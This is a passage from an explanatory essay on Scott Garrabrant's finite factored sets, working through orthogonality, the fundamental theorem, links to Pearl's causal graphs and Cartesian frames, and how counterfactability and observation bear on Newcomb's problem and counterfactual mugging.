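The second condition requires that *E* not tie the factors in *H* to the factors outside it. In the talk, Garrabrant explains it only by saying that without it there might be no smallest set. In the two-bit example, given that the bits match, either *First* or *Second* alone determines the first bit, but the empty set of factors does not. With only the first condition, there would therefore be two minimal sets and no smallest one.

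The second condition rules both out. If *H* contains only *First*, the hybrid of 00 and 11 takes its first bit from 00 and its second from 11. The result is 01, which isn't in *E*. If *H* contains only *Second*, the hybrid is 10, which isn't in *E* either. The only set left is {*First*, *Second*}, and this is the conditional history of both questions:

$$h(\textit{First} \mid \{00, 11\}) = h(\textit{Second} \mid \{00, 11\}) = \{\textit{First}, \textit{Second}\}$$

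Two questions are orthogonal given *E* if their histories given *E* share no factor. *First* and *Second* are orthogonal before we learn anything about the bits, but not once we learn that the bits match. They also aren't orthogonal if we learn that the bits differ, since the hybrids of 01 and 10 are 00 and 11.

*X* and *Y* are orthogonal given a question *Z*, written *X* ⊥ *Y* | *Z*, if they are orthogonal given each possible answer to *Z*. So *First* and *Second* are not orthogonal given *Match*.

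Learning something can also make questions orthogonal. Suppose we add a third bit, and all three bits are factors. "Do bits one and two match?" and "Do bits two and three match?" aren't orthogonal, because both have bit two in their histories. Once we know bit two, the first question depends only on bit one and the second only on bit three. Knowing bit two also doesn't make the possible values of one factor depend on the value of another, so the questions are orthogonal given bit two.

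### The fundamental theorem

The definitions so far don't mention probability, but the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets connects them to probability distributions. A probability distribution *P* on a factored set must make the factors independent, so the probability of an element is the product of the probabilities of its values for the factors.

**Theorem.** *X* ⊥ *Y* | *Z* if and only if, for every such distribution *P* and all answers *x*, *y* and *z* to the three questions,

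$$P(z)\,P(x \cap y \cap z) = P(x \cap z)\,P(y \cap z)$$

The equation is the usual definition of conditional independence, written so that it still makes sense when *P*(*z*) is zero. It means that once we know *z*, learning *x* doesn't change the probability of *y*.

For the left-to-right direction, suppose that *X* and *Y* are orthogonal given *Z*. Once we know the answer *z*, one group of factors determines *X* and a separate group determines *Y*. The factors were independent to begin with, and the second condition on conditional histories guarantees that learning *z* doesn't make the two groups dependent. So *X* and *Y* are independent given *z*, whatever the probabilities are.

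From right to left, the theorem means that if two questions share a factor, some distribution makes them dependent. It requires independence under every distribution because questions that share a factor can still be independent under a particular one. Suppose two fair coin tosses set the two bits. *First* and *Match* both depend on the first coin, yet they are independent, because the bits match half the time whatever the first one is. If the second coin instead lands on 0 with probability 51%, the bits match 51% of the time when the first is 0 and 49% of the time when it is 1, so the two questions are no longer independent. *First* and *Second*, by contrast, stay independent however biased the coins are.

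*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024), a later reworking of the theory, uses the same example but makes the first coin unfair. This is a mistake, because *First* and *Match* are independent as long as the second coin is fair, whatever the bias of the first.

Garrabrant's proof assigns a polynomial to each event. Let *a*₀ and *a*₁ stand for the two answers to *First*, and *b*₀ and *b*₁ for the two answers to *Second*. Each string becomes a product, such as *a*₀*b*₁ for 01, and an event is the sum of its strings:

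$$\text{all four strings:} \quad a_0b_0 + a_0b_1 + a_1b_0 + a_1b_1 = (a_0 + a_1)(b_0 + b_1)$$

$$\text{the bits match:} \quad a_0b_0 + a_1b_1$$

The polynomial for all four strings splits into one piece about the first bit and one about the second. The polynomial for "the bits match" doesn't split, which reflects the tie between the bits. Replacing the letters with probabilities turns each polynomial into the probability of its event, so if the equation in the theorem holds for every distribution, its two sides must be the same polynomial. A polynomial splits into irreducible pieces in essentially only one way, and Garrabrant uses this to show that *X* and *Y* can't share a factor.

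The theorem is a result in the sense used here, and it supports the definition of conditional orthogonality, which might otherwise look arbitrary. It doesn't support "before" as an account of time. The theorem is also about all distributions, but data come from only one, so inferring orthogonality from data requires assuming that there are no coincidences like the fair coin.

### Pearl's causal graphs

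Judea Pearl's theory of causality contains an older theorem of the same form. A causal graph has a node for each variable and arrows from causes to their direct effects. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. A probability distribution fits the graph if

$$P(x) = \prod_v P(x_v \mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(v)})$$

Here *x* assigns a value to every node, *x*<sub>*v*</sub> is the value of node *v*, and pa(*v*) is the set of parents, or direct causes, of *v*. In words, each variable depends directly only on its parents.

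*d-separation* is a rule for reading independence off such a graph. To apply it to two nodes, trace every path between them, ignoring the directions of the arrows, and check whether the nodes whose values we know block it. There are three cases for a node *B* in the middle of a path:

- In a chain, *A* → *B* → *C*, knowing *B* blocks the path. Rain makes the sidewalk wet and a wet sidewalk is slippery, but once we know the sidewalk is wet, rain tells us nothing more about whether it is slippery.
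- In a fork, *A* ← *B* → *C*, knowing *B* also blocks the path. This is the case of the three bits, where bit two affects both comparisons.
- In a collider, *A* → *B* ← *C*, the path is blocked until we learn *B* or one of its effects. This is the case of the two coins and whether they match.

Two nodes are d-separated if every path between them is blocked. By the classical theorem, this happens exactly when they are conditionally independent in every distribution that fits the graph. The table, adapted from one in the talk, lists the counterparts.

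| Causal graph | Finite factored set |
|---|---|
| a given list of variables | every partition of *S* |
| nodes and arrows | *S* and its factors |
| a path along the arrows from *X* to *Y* | *X* is before *Y* |
| no common ancestor, counting *X* and *Y* themselves | *X* and *Y* are orthogonal |
| d-separation | conditional orthogonality |

Unlike the nodes of a graph, the factors can't depend on each other. Rohin Shah gives the example of a graph in which rain affects whether the sidewalk is wet. The corresponding factored set has three factors: whether it rained, whether the sidewalk would be wet if it rained, and whether it would be wet if it didn't. These can be independent of one another. "Is the sidewalk wet?" is a question with all three factors in its history, not a factor itself, so rain comes strictly before it.

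Garrabrant and colleagues extend this to any causal graph with finitely many nodes and values, using one factor for each node and each combination of its parents' values. They prove that nodes are then d-separated exactly when they are conditionally orthogonal, and that one node is an ancestor of another exactly when it comes strictly before it.

Christiano starts from causal graphs, where each node can be thought of as a fixed function of its parents and its own source of noise. A factored set keeps the independent sources of noise but drops the graph, and anything we observe can be any function of those sources.

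With a factored set, we no longer have to choose the variables in advance. A graph with one node for each of our two bits doesn't include *Match*, but in the factored set *Match* is one of 15 variables, one for each partition of the four strings. We could add a node for *Match* to the graph, but d-separation can miss independences when some nodes are fixed functions of others. This matters most when a model describes the same thing at several levels of detail.

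However, graphs are easier to work with. Garrabrant told Filan that he couldn't picture conditional orthogonality as well as d-separation, even though conditional orthogonality has a shorter definition. He also said he still pictured a graph when working through one of his own examples.

### Cartesian frames as two-factor models

A *model* of a set of possible worlds *W* is a finite factored set (*S*, *B*) together with a function from *S* to *W*. Any finite frame in which both sides have at least two options gives a model with *S* = *A* × *E*. The two factors are "which option does the agent take?" and "which option does the environment take?", and the function is the frame's function from pairs to worlds. Garrabrant points out that a two-factor model of *W* is in effect a Cartesian frame over *W*, except that it doesn't record which factor is the agent.

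That information matters because without it, a powerless bystander can't be distinguished from an all-powerful agent. In each of their frames, one side has only one option. A question with only one answer can't be a factor, so both frames turn into the same factored set, with "which world?" as its only factor.

A factored set gives an order in time, which Garrabrant thinks Cartesian frames mostly fail to do. For example, an agent that sees the weather and chooses whether to carry an umbrella has four policies, and the weather has two states, so *S* has eight elements. The history of "Is it raining?" contains only the weather. The history of "Is the agent carrying an umbrella?" contains both the weather and the policy, because two of the policies depend on the weather. Rain is therefore strictly before the umbrella. If the agent can't see the weather, whether it carries an umbrella depends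 only on its own choice, and the two questions are orthogonal. The order in the first case fits the hint from the theory of frames that what an agent observes should come before what it controls.

### What the definitions assume

*S* must be finite, and the definitions refer to every element of it. Histories may not exist in an infinite factored set. For the Game of Life on a 5 × 5 starting board, *S* has 2²⁵ elements, or more than 33 million. A theorist can describe such a set without listing it, but an embedded agent that had to store every element separately would soon run out of memory, and the definitions include no smaller substitute that it could use.

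The theorem also assumes that the factors are independent. This doesn't limit which distributions the theory can describe, because any distribution on *S* fits the factorization with "which element?" as its only factor. But with only one factor, no two questions that have more than one answer are orthogonal, and each is before the other. A factored set is useful only if someone has found or assumed a finer factorization. Garrabrant's objection to Pearl's ready-made variables applies equally to a factored set whose factors someone has just written down. His answer is to infer the factors from data.

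The definitions don't include agents, beliefs or goals. To use a factored set for embedded agency, a theorist has to add an interpretation, for example by treating one partition as an agent's choice. Garrabrant told Filan that part of his aim was to avoid having to decide which partitions count as agents. He also said he felt somewhat more confused about how to define an agent than before he developed factored sets.

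## Do they say what would happen if the agent chose differently?

Before an embedded agent can reject an option as worse, something must determine what would happen if the agent took that option.

Demski and Garrabrant consider two simple ways for an agent to find out what would happen if it acted differently, and neither works reliably. One is to leave the agent slightly unsure of what it will do, so that it can condition on any action without dividing by zero. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When it considers going right, it expects to be broken, with the harm that would bring, so it keeps going left. The other way is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes each action at random, at times it can't predict. Suppose this agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an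 excellent judge of character. A random theft might go well for the agent because nobody could have predicted it, but being disposed to steal would lose it the job. In both cases the agent evaluates an action as the result of damage or chance, but its decision depends on what would happen if it chose that action deliberately.

### What a frame stipulates

A Cartesian frame takes the result of every option as given. We find what would have happened under a different option by moving to another row in the same column, so the answer depends on what the columns stand for.

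In Newcomb's problem, the open box holds $1,000, and the closed box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the closed box. The two frames below are over the same four worlds, and their cells show the agent's winnings.

| First frame | box full | box empty | | Second frame | predictor right | predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | | one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
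| both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | | both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Switching to both boxes always adds $1,000 in the first frame, but in the second it costs the agent $999,000 if the predictor is right. Both tables satisfy the definition of a frame and the theory favours neither, so frames leave this problem untouched in the sense used here.

### Building a world out of two others

Factored sets offer more, because their factors make it possible to combine two worlds into a third. (The elements of *S* play the part of worlds here.) Given a set of factors *C* and two worlds *s* and *t*, the *chimera function* returns the hybrid

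$$\chi_C(s, t)$$

which takes its answers to the factors in *C* from *s* and the rest from *t*, as in the definition of a history. Garrabrant also reads the function as a kind of surgery. We start with *t*, change the factors in *C* to the values they have in *s*, and leave the other factors alone. For example, suppose *First* and *Second* are the factors and the actual string is 01. Changing the first bit to 1 gives 11. The answer to *Match* changes too, as a side effect.

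The result is always another element of *S*, so this surgery never produces an impossible world. This matters for a philosophical version of the problem, discussed in Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*. If a person had chosen differently, it seems that no law of nature would have been violated and that the universe would have had the same initial conditions. But if the laws are deterministic, standard theories of counterfactuals imply that one of these claims is false. With the chimera function, when the factors are initial conditions, the first claim is true and the second is false. On a Game of Life board, for instance, a cell that would be dead after one step can be made alive only by starting with different cells.

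There are 512 ways to fill the 3 × 3 square in the cell's history, and 140 of them leave the middle cell alive. Supposing that this cell had been alive doesn't specify which of the 140 to use, and they can have different effects on the neighbouring cells.

### Events that are specific enough

Garrabrant's answer is to ask whether the missing detail matters. Let *M* be a high-level world model, a partition of *S* that records only what the agent cares about. (Garrabrant calls it *W*.) Let *E* be an event that holds in some worlds but not in all, and let *H* be the history of the question "does *E* happen?". Then *E* is *counterfactable* relative to *M* if

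$$X \perp M \mid E \quad \text{for every question } X \text{ with } h(X) \subseteq H$$

In words, once we know that *E* happened, we learn nothing more about *M* from how it happened. An equivalent test is easier to apply. The event is counterfactable if, starting from any world in *E*, we can't change the answer to *M* by changing only factors in *H* while staying in *E*. The 2021 paper defines the concept for whole questions, and Garrabrant later adapted it to single events.

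For a counterfactable event, we can define an operation that makes the event happen in any world *s*:

$$\mathrm{do}_E(s) = \text{the answer to } M \text{ in the world } \chi_H(e, s), \text{ for any } e \in E$$

The operation takes the factors in the event's history *H* from a world *e* where the event *E* happens, and all other factors from *s*. Garrabrant proves that the choice of *e* makes no difference. Two choices of *e* give two worlds that are both in *E* and differ only on factors in *H*, so by the test above they have the same answer to *M*.

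The two-bit strings show how this works. Suppose first that the agent cares about the whole string, so *M* is the question "which string?".

| Factors | Event | Result from 01 | Result from 10 | Counterfactable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First*, *Second* | the first bit is 1 | 11 | 10 | yes |
| *First*, *Second* | the bits match | 00 or 11 | 00 or 11 | no |
| *First*, *Match* | the bits match | 00 | 11 | yes |

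In the first row, the event's history is *First* alone, and the event fixes its value, so nothing is left to fill in. In the second row, the history contains both factors, so the operation would replace the whole string with either 00 or 11, but "the bits match" doesn't determine which. If the agent cares only about whether the bits match, *M* is *Match*. Both 00 and 11 have the same value of *Match*, so the event becomes counterfactable. The definition doesn't use probabilities, so it doesn't matter whether the coins that set the bits are fair.

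In the third row, *Match* is now a factor itself, so we can make the bits match without changing the first bit. The two frames for Newcomb's problem differ in the same way, since the predictor is right exactly when the prediction matches the action. The answer to "what would have happened?", like the order in time, depends on which factors someone has chosen.

When *M* distinguishes every world, the counterfactable events are exactly those that fix the values of some factors and leave the rest free. Other events are too vague to be counterfactable. Garrabrant explains that someone may know what would follow from doing *X* and from doing *Y*, and still have no answer for "*X* or *Y*", because that description omits a detail. He compares this to showing a picture on a higher-resolution monitor, where there may be no single best way to fill in the extra pixels.

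An event that is too vague always contains a more specific event, called a *refinement*, that is counterfactable. To get one, we can pick any world in *E* and fix every factor in *H* at its value in that world. Garrabrant also requires the refinement to come no later than *E*, so the refinement's history has to lie inside *H*. Without this rule, we could refine "the first bit is 1" to "the string is 11", which would also change the second bit unnecessarily.

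This means the agent has to ask which specific event a vague description stands for, rather than what would happen if a vague event occurred.

### Two rules for choosing a refinement

The two main theories of rational choice, evidential and causal decision theory, can both be read as answers to the question of what would happen if the agent chose differently. According to Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, the value of an option depends on what the option is evidence for in evidential decision theory, and on what the agent believes it would cause in causal decision theory. In 2022 Garrabrant turned each theory into a rule for choosing a refinement. He thinks both rules are bad, and gives them only to show that his framework can express them.

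The evidential rule needs a probability distribution *P* that gives every world some probability. It considers every way of fixing all the factors in *H* that makes *E* happen, and picks one at random with probability *P*(*E*′ | *E*). Suppose the first bit is 1 with probability 0.8, the second is 1 with probability 0.5, and *E* is "the bits match". Then

$$P(11) = 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4, \qquad P(00) = 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$$

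and the bits match with probability 0.5. The rule therefore refines "the bits match" to 11 with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and to 00 with probability 0.2.

If we also draw the starting world from *P*, the outcomes have the same probabilities as if we had conditioned on *E*. But this version starts from a particular world and keeps part of it, whereas ordinary evidential decision theory has no starting world. For example, if there were a third bit with its own coin, making the first two bits match would leave the third unchanged.

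The rule goes wrong for the agent on the left-hand path. Nearly all the probability of "goes right" comes from worlds where a cosmic ray has struck, so the rule refines "goes right" to "goes right after damage from a cosmic ray". That is specific enough, but it isn't what the agent was considering.

The causal rule requires a causal graph instead of a distribution. The factored set has one factor for each node, and the parts of that factor are *response functions*, which specify the node's value for each combination of its parents' values. Thomas Kehrenberg works through this kind of translation from a graph to independent factors in *Exploring Finite Factored Sets with some toy examples* (2022). To set a node to a given value, the causal rule replaces its response function with one that always returns that value. This leaves the node's parents unchanged. The rule covers only events that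 assign values to nodes.

Garrabrant's main result here is that the two rules agree about any counterfactable event to which both apply. Suppose *E* is counterfactable relative to *M*, and *E*′ is any refinement of *E* that comes no later. Making *E*′ happen in a world *s* gives a new world that lies in *E*′, and therefore in *E*. The new world also matches *s* on every factor outside *H*, and within *E* those factors determine the answer to *M*. So every permitted refinement leads to the same answer, whichever rule picks it.

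It follows that evidential and causal decision theory lead to the same choice if all of the agent's options are counterfactable and *M* is detailed enough to determine how much the agent likes each outcome. The result applies to agents that make no observations, so an "option" here is an entire policy chosen in advance.

Unlike conditioning, the do-operation uses no probabilities, so it gives an answer for a counterfactable option even if the agent is certain not to take it. The option must still appear in some element of *S*, and an agent that can prove which option it will take, like those misled by spurious proofs, may find no consistent world containing the other option.

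### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which the two theories disagree. A small model shows where the disagreement comes from.

The agent is disposed either to take one box or to take both, with equal probability. The predictor reads this disposition and fills the closed box if the agent is disposed to take only that box. One of four response functions then determines the agent's action from its disposition. With probability 0.97, the agent follows its disposition. With probability 0.01 each, it takes one box regardless, takes both regardless, or does the opposite of its disposition. The disposition and the response function are the two factors of a factored set with eight worlds.

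| Response function | Probability | Disposed to take one (box full) | Disposed to take both (box empty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| follow the disposition | 0.97 | takes one, $1,000,000 | takes both, $1,000 |
| always take one | 0.01 | takes one, $1,000,000 | takes one, $0 |
| always take both | 0.01 | takes both, $1,001,000 | takes both, $1,000 |
| defy the disposition | 0.01 | takes both, $1,001,000 | takes one, $0 |

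The model treats the response function as a single factor, as the causal rule requires. The later construction by Garrabrant and colleagues uses a separate factor for what the agent would do under each disposition. Those two factors would have to be independent, which rules out these exact probabilities, but the values below would be the same.

Let *M* record only how much money the agent gets. The event "takes one box" happens in four of the eight worlds, and both factors are in its history. The agent gets $1,000,000 in two of those worlds and nothing in the other two. The event isn't counterfactable relative to *M*, so the result depends on the refinement.

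Under the evidential rule, the agent's choice depends on the probabilities of the four worlds. The agent takes a single full box with probability 0.5 × (0.97 + 0.01) = 0.49, and a single empty one with probability 0.5 × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.01. So the box is full with probability 0.49/0.50 = 0.98, given that the agent takes only one. By the same reasoning, the box is full with probability 0.02, given that the agent takes both.

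The causal rule refines "takes one box" to "always takes one", which fixes the response function and leaves the disposition unchanged. The box is then full with probability 0.5, whatever the agent does.

| Average winnings | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| evidential rule | $980,000 | $21,000 |
| causal rule | $500,000 | $501,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, evidential decision theory recommends taking one box, and causal decision theory recommends taking both. They also disagree about whether an agent that was disposed to take both boxes, and got $1,000 by doing so, would have been richer if it had taken only one. Under the causal rule it would have found that box empty and got nothing, whereas under the evidential rule it would very probably have got $1,000,000, because that rule assumes a different disposition as well as a different action.

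The two rules agree if the predictor ignores the disposition and fills the closed box based on a fair coin toss. The money in that box then depends on a factor outside the history of the action. The event "takes one box" still doesn't determine whether the agent followed its disposition, but this no longer affects the money, so the event is counterfactable relative to *M*. Both rules then assign a value of $500,000 to taking one box and $501,000 to taking both.

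It also disappears if we keep the original predictor and describe the options more fully. "Is disposed to take one box, and follows that disposition" is worth $1,000,000 under either rule, and "always takes one box, whatever its disposition" is worth $500,000. All that is left to argue about is which of these an agent is choosing when it decides to take one box. (If the agent can see into the closed box, there is the additional question of whether it observes the contents.)

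This states the problem better by turning the usual debate, over whether a rational agent should care about evidence or causes, into a question about what "take one box" leaves out. But the problem is harder than the model makes it look, because the modeler has already divided the agent into a disposition and a response function and given the predictor access to only one of them. A real agent would have to work out that division for itself.

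### Histories that reach back over almost everything

A commenter on Garrabrant's proposal doubted that real events are ever counterfactable in a useful way. Light can cross the Earth in a fraction of a second, so nearly everything that has happened on Earth could have influenced any given event and belongs to its history. For example, we might ask what would have happened if it had snowed in Vermont last night, holding the previous day's weather fixed. But that weather didn't lead to snow, so the question makes less sense the closer we look. It seems an event would have to specify more or less the whole state of the world at some moment to be counterfactable.

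Garrabrant replied that the definition is for updateless agents, which choose a policy for every situation in advance and are computationally intractable anyway. He added that an agent that updates on what it knows could use a conditional version. His example is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If the prisoners take as given everything that happened before they entered separate cells, the remaining histories are much smaller.

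In the example of the two bits, the event "the bits match" is too vague to be counterfactable at first. It could become counterfactable once we know that the first bit is 1, because then only the second bit can vary and the event just means "the second bit is 1".

However, taking the past as given can also settle the disputed question. If we take the agent's disposition as given in Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box are given too. "Takes one box" and "takes both" are then both counterfactable, and taking both is always worth $1,000 more, which is the causal answer. The same could happen to the prisoners if they take their shared way of thinking as given. So a conditional version needs a rule for how much of the past to hold fixed, and that rule would decide much of what a decision theory is supposed to decide.

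He also replied that a high-level *M* shrinks the relevant histories. If an agent cares only about whether its flight leaves on time, most details of how the snow came about make no difference. This is probably the most useful of his replies, but what the agent cares about determines *M*, so it can't choose a coarser *M* just to make its decisions easier. In the Newcomb model, *M* records only money, and the options still aren't counterfactable.

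He also suggested that counterfactability could be a matter of degree. Adding details to an event could make what remains of its history matter less, until the event is close enough to counterfactable. That seems right for an agent with limited resources, but he gave no measure of how close an event is, and no bound on how badly a decision can go if the agent treats a nearly counterfactable option as exactly counterfactable. Counterfactability is a definition, the do-operation and the agreement between the rules come with results, and the conditional and approximate versions are proposals.

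### Which refinement is right

The remaining uncertainty predates factored sets. The blog post *Decision theory* used Pearl's causal networks to explain what people calculate when they imagine acting differently. The networks provide a general method, but there are several plausible ways to set one up for an agent, and they lead to different answers. In the words of its subtitle, Pearl "still leaves us with at least three alternatives". Factored sets make the alternatives easier to compare, since each is a choice of refinement for the same event.

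Garrabrant thinks the right refinement depends on how the agent reaches its decision. When someone plays a prisoner's dilemma against a person with a similar psychology, part of the decision comes from reasoning the two share, and part from private reasoning. The other player's action depends on the shared part but not on the private part. Garrabrant expects the truth to lie somewhere between the causal rule, which treats the whole decision as private, and the evidential rule, which treats it all as shared.

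We can put a number on this in the Newcomb model. Suppose that "take one box" stands for "be disposed to take one box, and follow that disposition" with probability *q*, and otherwise for "take one box whatever the disposition". Treat "take both" in the same way. The average winnings are

$$\text{one box: } 500{,}000 + 500{,}000\,q \qquad\qquad \text{both boxes: } 501{,}000 - 500{,}000\,q$$

The causal rule corresponds to *q* = 0, and the evidential rule gives the same values as *q* = 0.96. With these prizes, taking one box is better whenever *q* is above 0.001. An agent that follows Garrabrant in rejecting both extremes should therefore almost certainly take one box, even without a good estimate of *q*.

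Other problems leave less room for error. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma gives each player 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Let *q* be the probability that shared reasoning leads both players to the same choice, and suppose that otherwise the other player cooperates half the time. The expected payoff is 1.5 + 1.5*q* for cooperating and 3 − 2*q* for defecting, so the agent should cooperate only if *q* is above 3/7 (about 0.43).

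Kment rejects both causal and evidential decision theory, but he doesn't look for the answer in the agent's reasoning. He takes Newcomb's problem to support the causal theory, and examples by the philosopher Arif Ahmed to support the evidential one. He proposes asking how likely a good outcome is in worlds where the agent takes the option and everything that its decision doesn't causally affect is as it actually is. This resembles the chimera function, which also carries part of the actual world over unchanged. But for Kment, causation determines which part that is, and it would presumably include a disposition that formed before the decision.

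The chimera function either keeps or replaces each factor, with no intermediate setting, although choosing a refinement at random, as the evidential rule does, can produce a similar effect to an intermediate setting on average. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) instead puts the factual and counterfactual worlds in a single product space, with one probability measure over both, so the two worlds can be independent, fully synchronised or somewhere in between.

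If Garrabrant is right, an agent needs to know how much of its reasoning it shares with predictors and other agents. A factored set can represent this shared reasoning once someone has divided the agent's decision into the right factors, but Garrabrant gives no procedure for finding those factors.

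## What do they say about prediction and observation?

An agent usually treats what it has seen as settled and chooses on that basis. Newcomb's problem shows that treating too much as settled can determine what the agent does. Garrabrant's definition of observation is a test for which facts an agent can safely treat as settled before choosing.

### When it is safe to assume something

Let *A* be a partition of *S* whose parts are an agent's options, let *E* be an event, and let *X*<sub>*E*</sub> be the question "does *E* happen?". In Garrabrant's definition, *A observes E* relative to the high-level world model *M* if

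$$A \perp X_E \qquad \text{and} \qquad A \perp M \mid S \setminus E$$

The left condition means that the agent's choice doesn't affect whether *E* happens. The right condition means that if *E* doesn't happen, the choice doesn't affect anything the agent cares about.

*E* doesn't have to happen for the agent to observe it in this sense. The agent only has to be safe in acting as if it does. We can see why by adding probabilities and utilities, which the definition itself doesn't use. Let *V*(*a*) be the average value of option *a*, and *V*(*a* | *E*) its average value when *E* happens. If the choice doesn't affect the probability of *E*, then for any two options

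$$V(a) - V(b) = P(E)\,[V(a \mid E) - V(b \mid E)] + P(\text{not } E)\,[V(a \mid \text{not } E) - V(b \mid \text{not } E)]$$

If the choice also makes no difference when *E* fails, the last bracket is zero, so the option that is best if *E* happens is best overall. The agent therefore loses nothing by assuming *E*, even if *E* turns out to be false.

It follows that an agent can observe both an event and its opposite only if its choice never affects *M* at all. An agent that looks outside before deciding about its umbrella therefore doesn't observe rain as a whole, because its policy also determines what it does in the sun. To cover such agents, Garrabrant extends the definition to partitions. *A* observes *X* = {*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ} if *A* ⊥ *X* and *A* splits into partitions *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ, which together carry the same information as *A*, such that

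$$A_i \perp M \mid S \setminus x_i \quad \text{for each } i$$

Roughly, the agent divides into subagents, and each one observes a different answer to *X*.

In the umbrella example, suppose the three factors are the weather, whether the agent would carry an umbrella in rain, and whether it would carry one in sun. The agent's plan for each kind of weather makes a difference only in that weather, and neither plan affects the weather, so the agent observes the weather.

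Under the factored-set definition, the agent doesn't observe the weather if its whole policy is a single factor with four values. The plan for rain and the plan for sun then both have that factor in their histories, so the plan for rain isn't orthogonal to what happens in the sun. The agent's Cartesian frame has the same four rows whether the policy is one factor or two, and under the definition for frames the agent does observe the weather. The factored-set definition is stricter because it requires the two plans to be separate, so that neither is evidence about the other.

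Both versions are definitions in the sense used here. Two puzzles about prediction show what they exclude.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. One holds $1,000, and the other holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The predictor fills the second box if it expects that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full.

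The predictor has to base its decision on this one hypothetical situation because it couldn't follow the simpler rule "fill the box if the agent will in fact take only one". An agent might take both boxes if the large one is full and only one if it is empty, and then the predictor would break the rule whether or not it filled the box.

In Newcomb's problem, evidential and causal decision theory disagree about what to do when the box is closed, but both recommend taking both boxes when the agent can see inside it. An agent that sees $1,000,000 learns nothing more about the money from its own choice, and its choice can't make the money vanish. But agents that reason this way rarely see a full box.

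The agent has four policies. In the next table, the columns stand for whether the predictor gets its prediction right.

| If full / if empty | predictor right | predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| take one / take one | full, $1,000,000 | empty, $0 |
| take one / take both | full, $1,000,000 | empty, $1,000 |
| take both / take one | empty, $0 | full, $1,001,000 |
| take both / take both | empty, $1,000 | full, $1,001,000 |

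Each column contains some worlds where the box is full and some where it is empty. By the column lemma, the agent can't observe the contents in the formal sense, even though it is looking at them.

The factored set can have three factors: the plan for a full box, the plan for an empty box, and whether the predictor is right. The history of "is the large box full?" contains the plan for a full box and whether the predictor is right. The history of the agent's choice of policy also contains the plan for a full box, so the choice isn't orthogonal to the box's contents. Garrabrant states this conclusion in one sentence, without a model.

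In the model, the agent's plan for an empty box affects neither whether the box is full nor what happens when it is. So the part of the agent that decides what to do about an empty box observes that the box is empty and can safely assume so. Only the part that decides what to do about a full box can't safely assume that the box is full.

The average winnings are consistent with this. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the best policy is to take only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. This wins $990,010 on average, while always taking both wins $11,000.

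However, someone who accepts causal decision theory could use a different frame, with the columns "box full" and "box empty". The four policies cover every combination of acts across the two columns, and the agent observes the contents as the umbrella-carrier observes the weather. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in each column. As with the closed box, the theory of Cartesian frames gives no reason to prefer either frame, so the contents are unobservable only for someone who has already decided that they vary with the policy.

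### Counterfactual mugging

In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a perfectly honest and reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Omega explains all this after the coin has landed tails, and the game will never be repeated. The question is whether the agent should pay.

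| | heads | tails |
|---|---|---|
| pay when asked | wins $10,000 | loses $100 |
| refuse when asked | wins nothing | loses nothing |

Before the toss, being disposed to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and being disposed to refuse has an expected value of zero. An agent that knew about the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused to pay, but this agent learns of the game too late to do that.

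Commenters on the post disagree about whether the earlier calculation still counts. One says that if Omega had instead told the agent it missed out on $10,000 because it was the sort to refuse, the agent would wish it were the sort to pay. Another replies that the coin has already landed and paying now can't win anything.

According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing to pay. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory recommends paying, because the decision influences what happens on heads as well as on tails. An ordinary agent that has observed *o* picks the act with the highest average value given *o*. An updateless agent keeps its original probabilities and picks the policy π with the highest average value over all the worlds it started with. It then performs π(*o*), the act that π prescribes for *o*. In Drescher's puzzle,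 an updateless agent takes only the full box.

Tails isn't observable in the frame for the mugging, because two rows are missing. One is "pay if tails, otherwise refuse", which would lose $100 on tails and win nothing on heads. The other is "refuse if tails, otherwise pay", which would win $10,000 on heads and lose nothing on tails. Omega's rule makes both impossible, because the agent's single disposition determines the outcome in both columns. The column lemma alone doesn't rule out that the agent observes the coin, since each column lies entirely inside or entirely outside "tails".

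The factored set has two factors, the coin and the agent's disposition. The disposition doesn't affect the coin, but if the coin lands heads, it determines whether the agent gets $10,000, so the choice isn't orthogonal to *M* given heads. If *E* is "tails", the term in the formula for *V*(*a*) − *V*(*b*) that covers worlds where *E* is false is 0.5 × $10,000. Assuming tails would leave out this term.

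The agent sees how the coin landed but can't "observe" it, because "observe" here means "can safely assume". Anyone who thinks the agent should refuse to pay will say that it can safely assume tails, and the definition allows for that view too. Suppose that the agent, having seen tails, no longer cares what would have happened on heads. Its *M* then puts all the heads-worlds into one part. Given heads, the choice makes no difference to this *M*, so the agent does observe tails, and keeping the $100 is better.

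People who would pay and people who would refuse can therefore both use the definition, with different versions of *M*. In this puzzle and in Drescher's, frames and factored sets describe what the two sides disagree about but don't determine which action to take.

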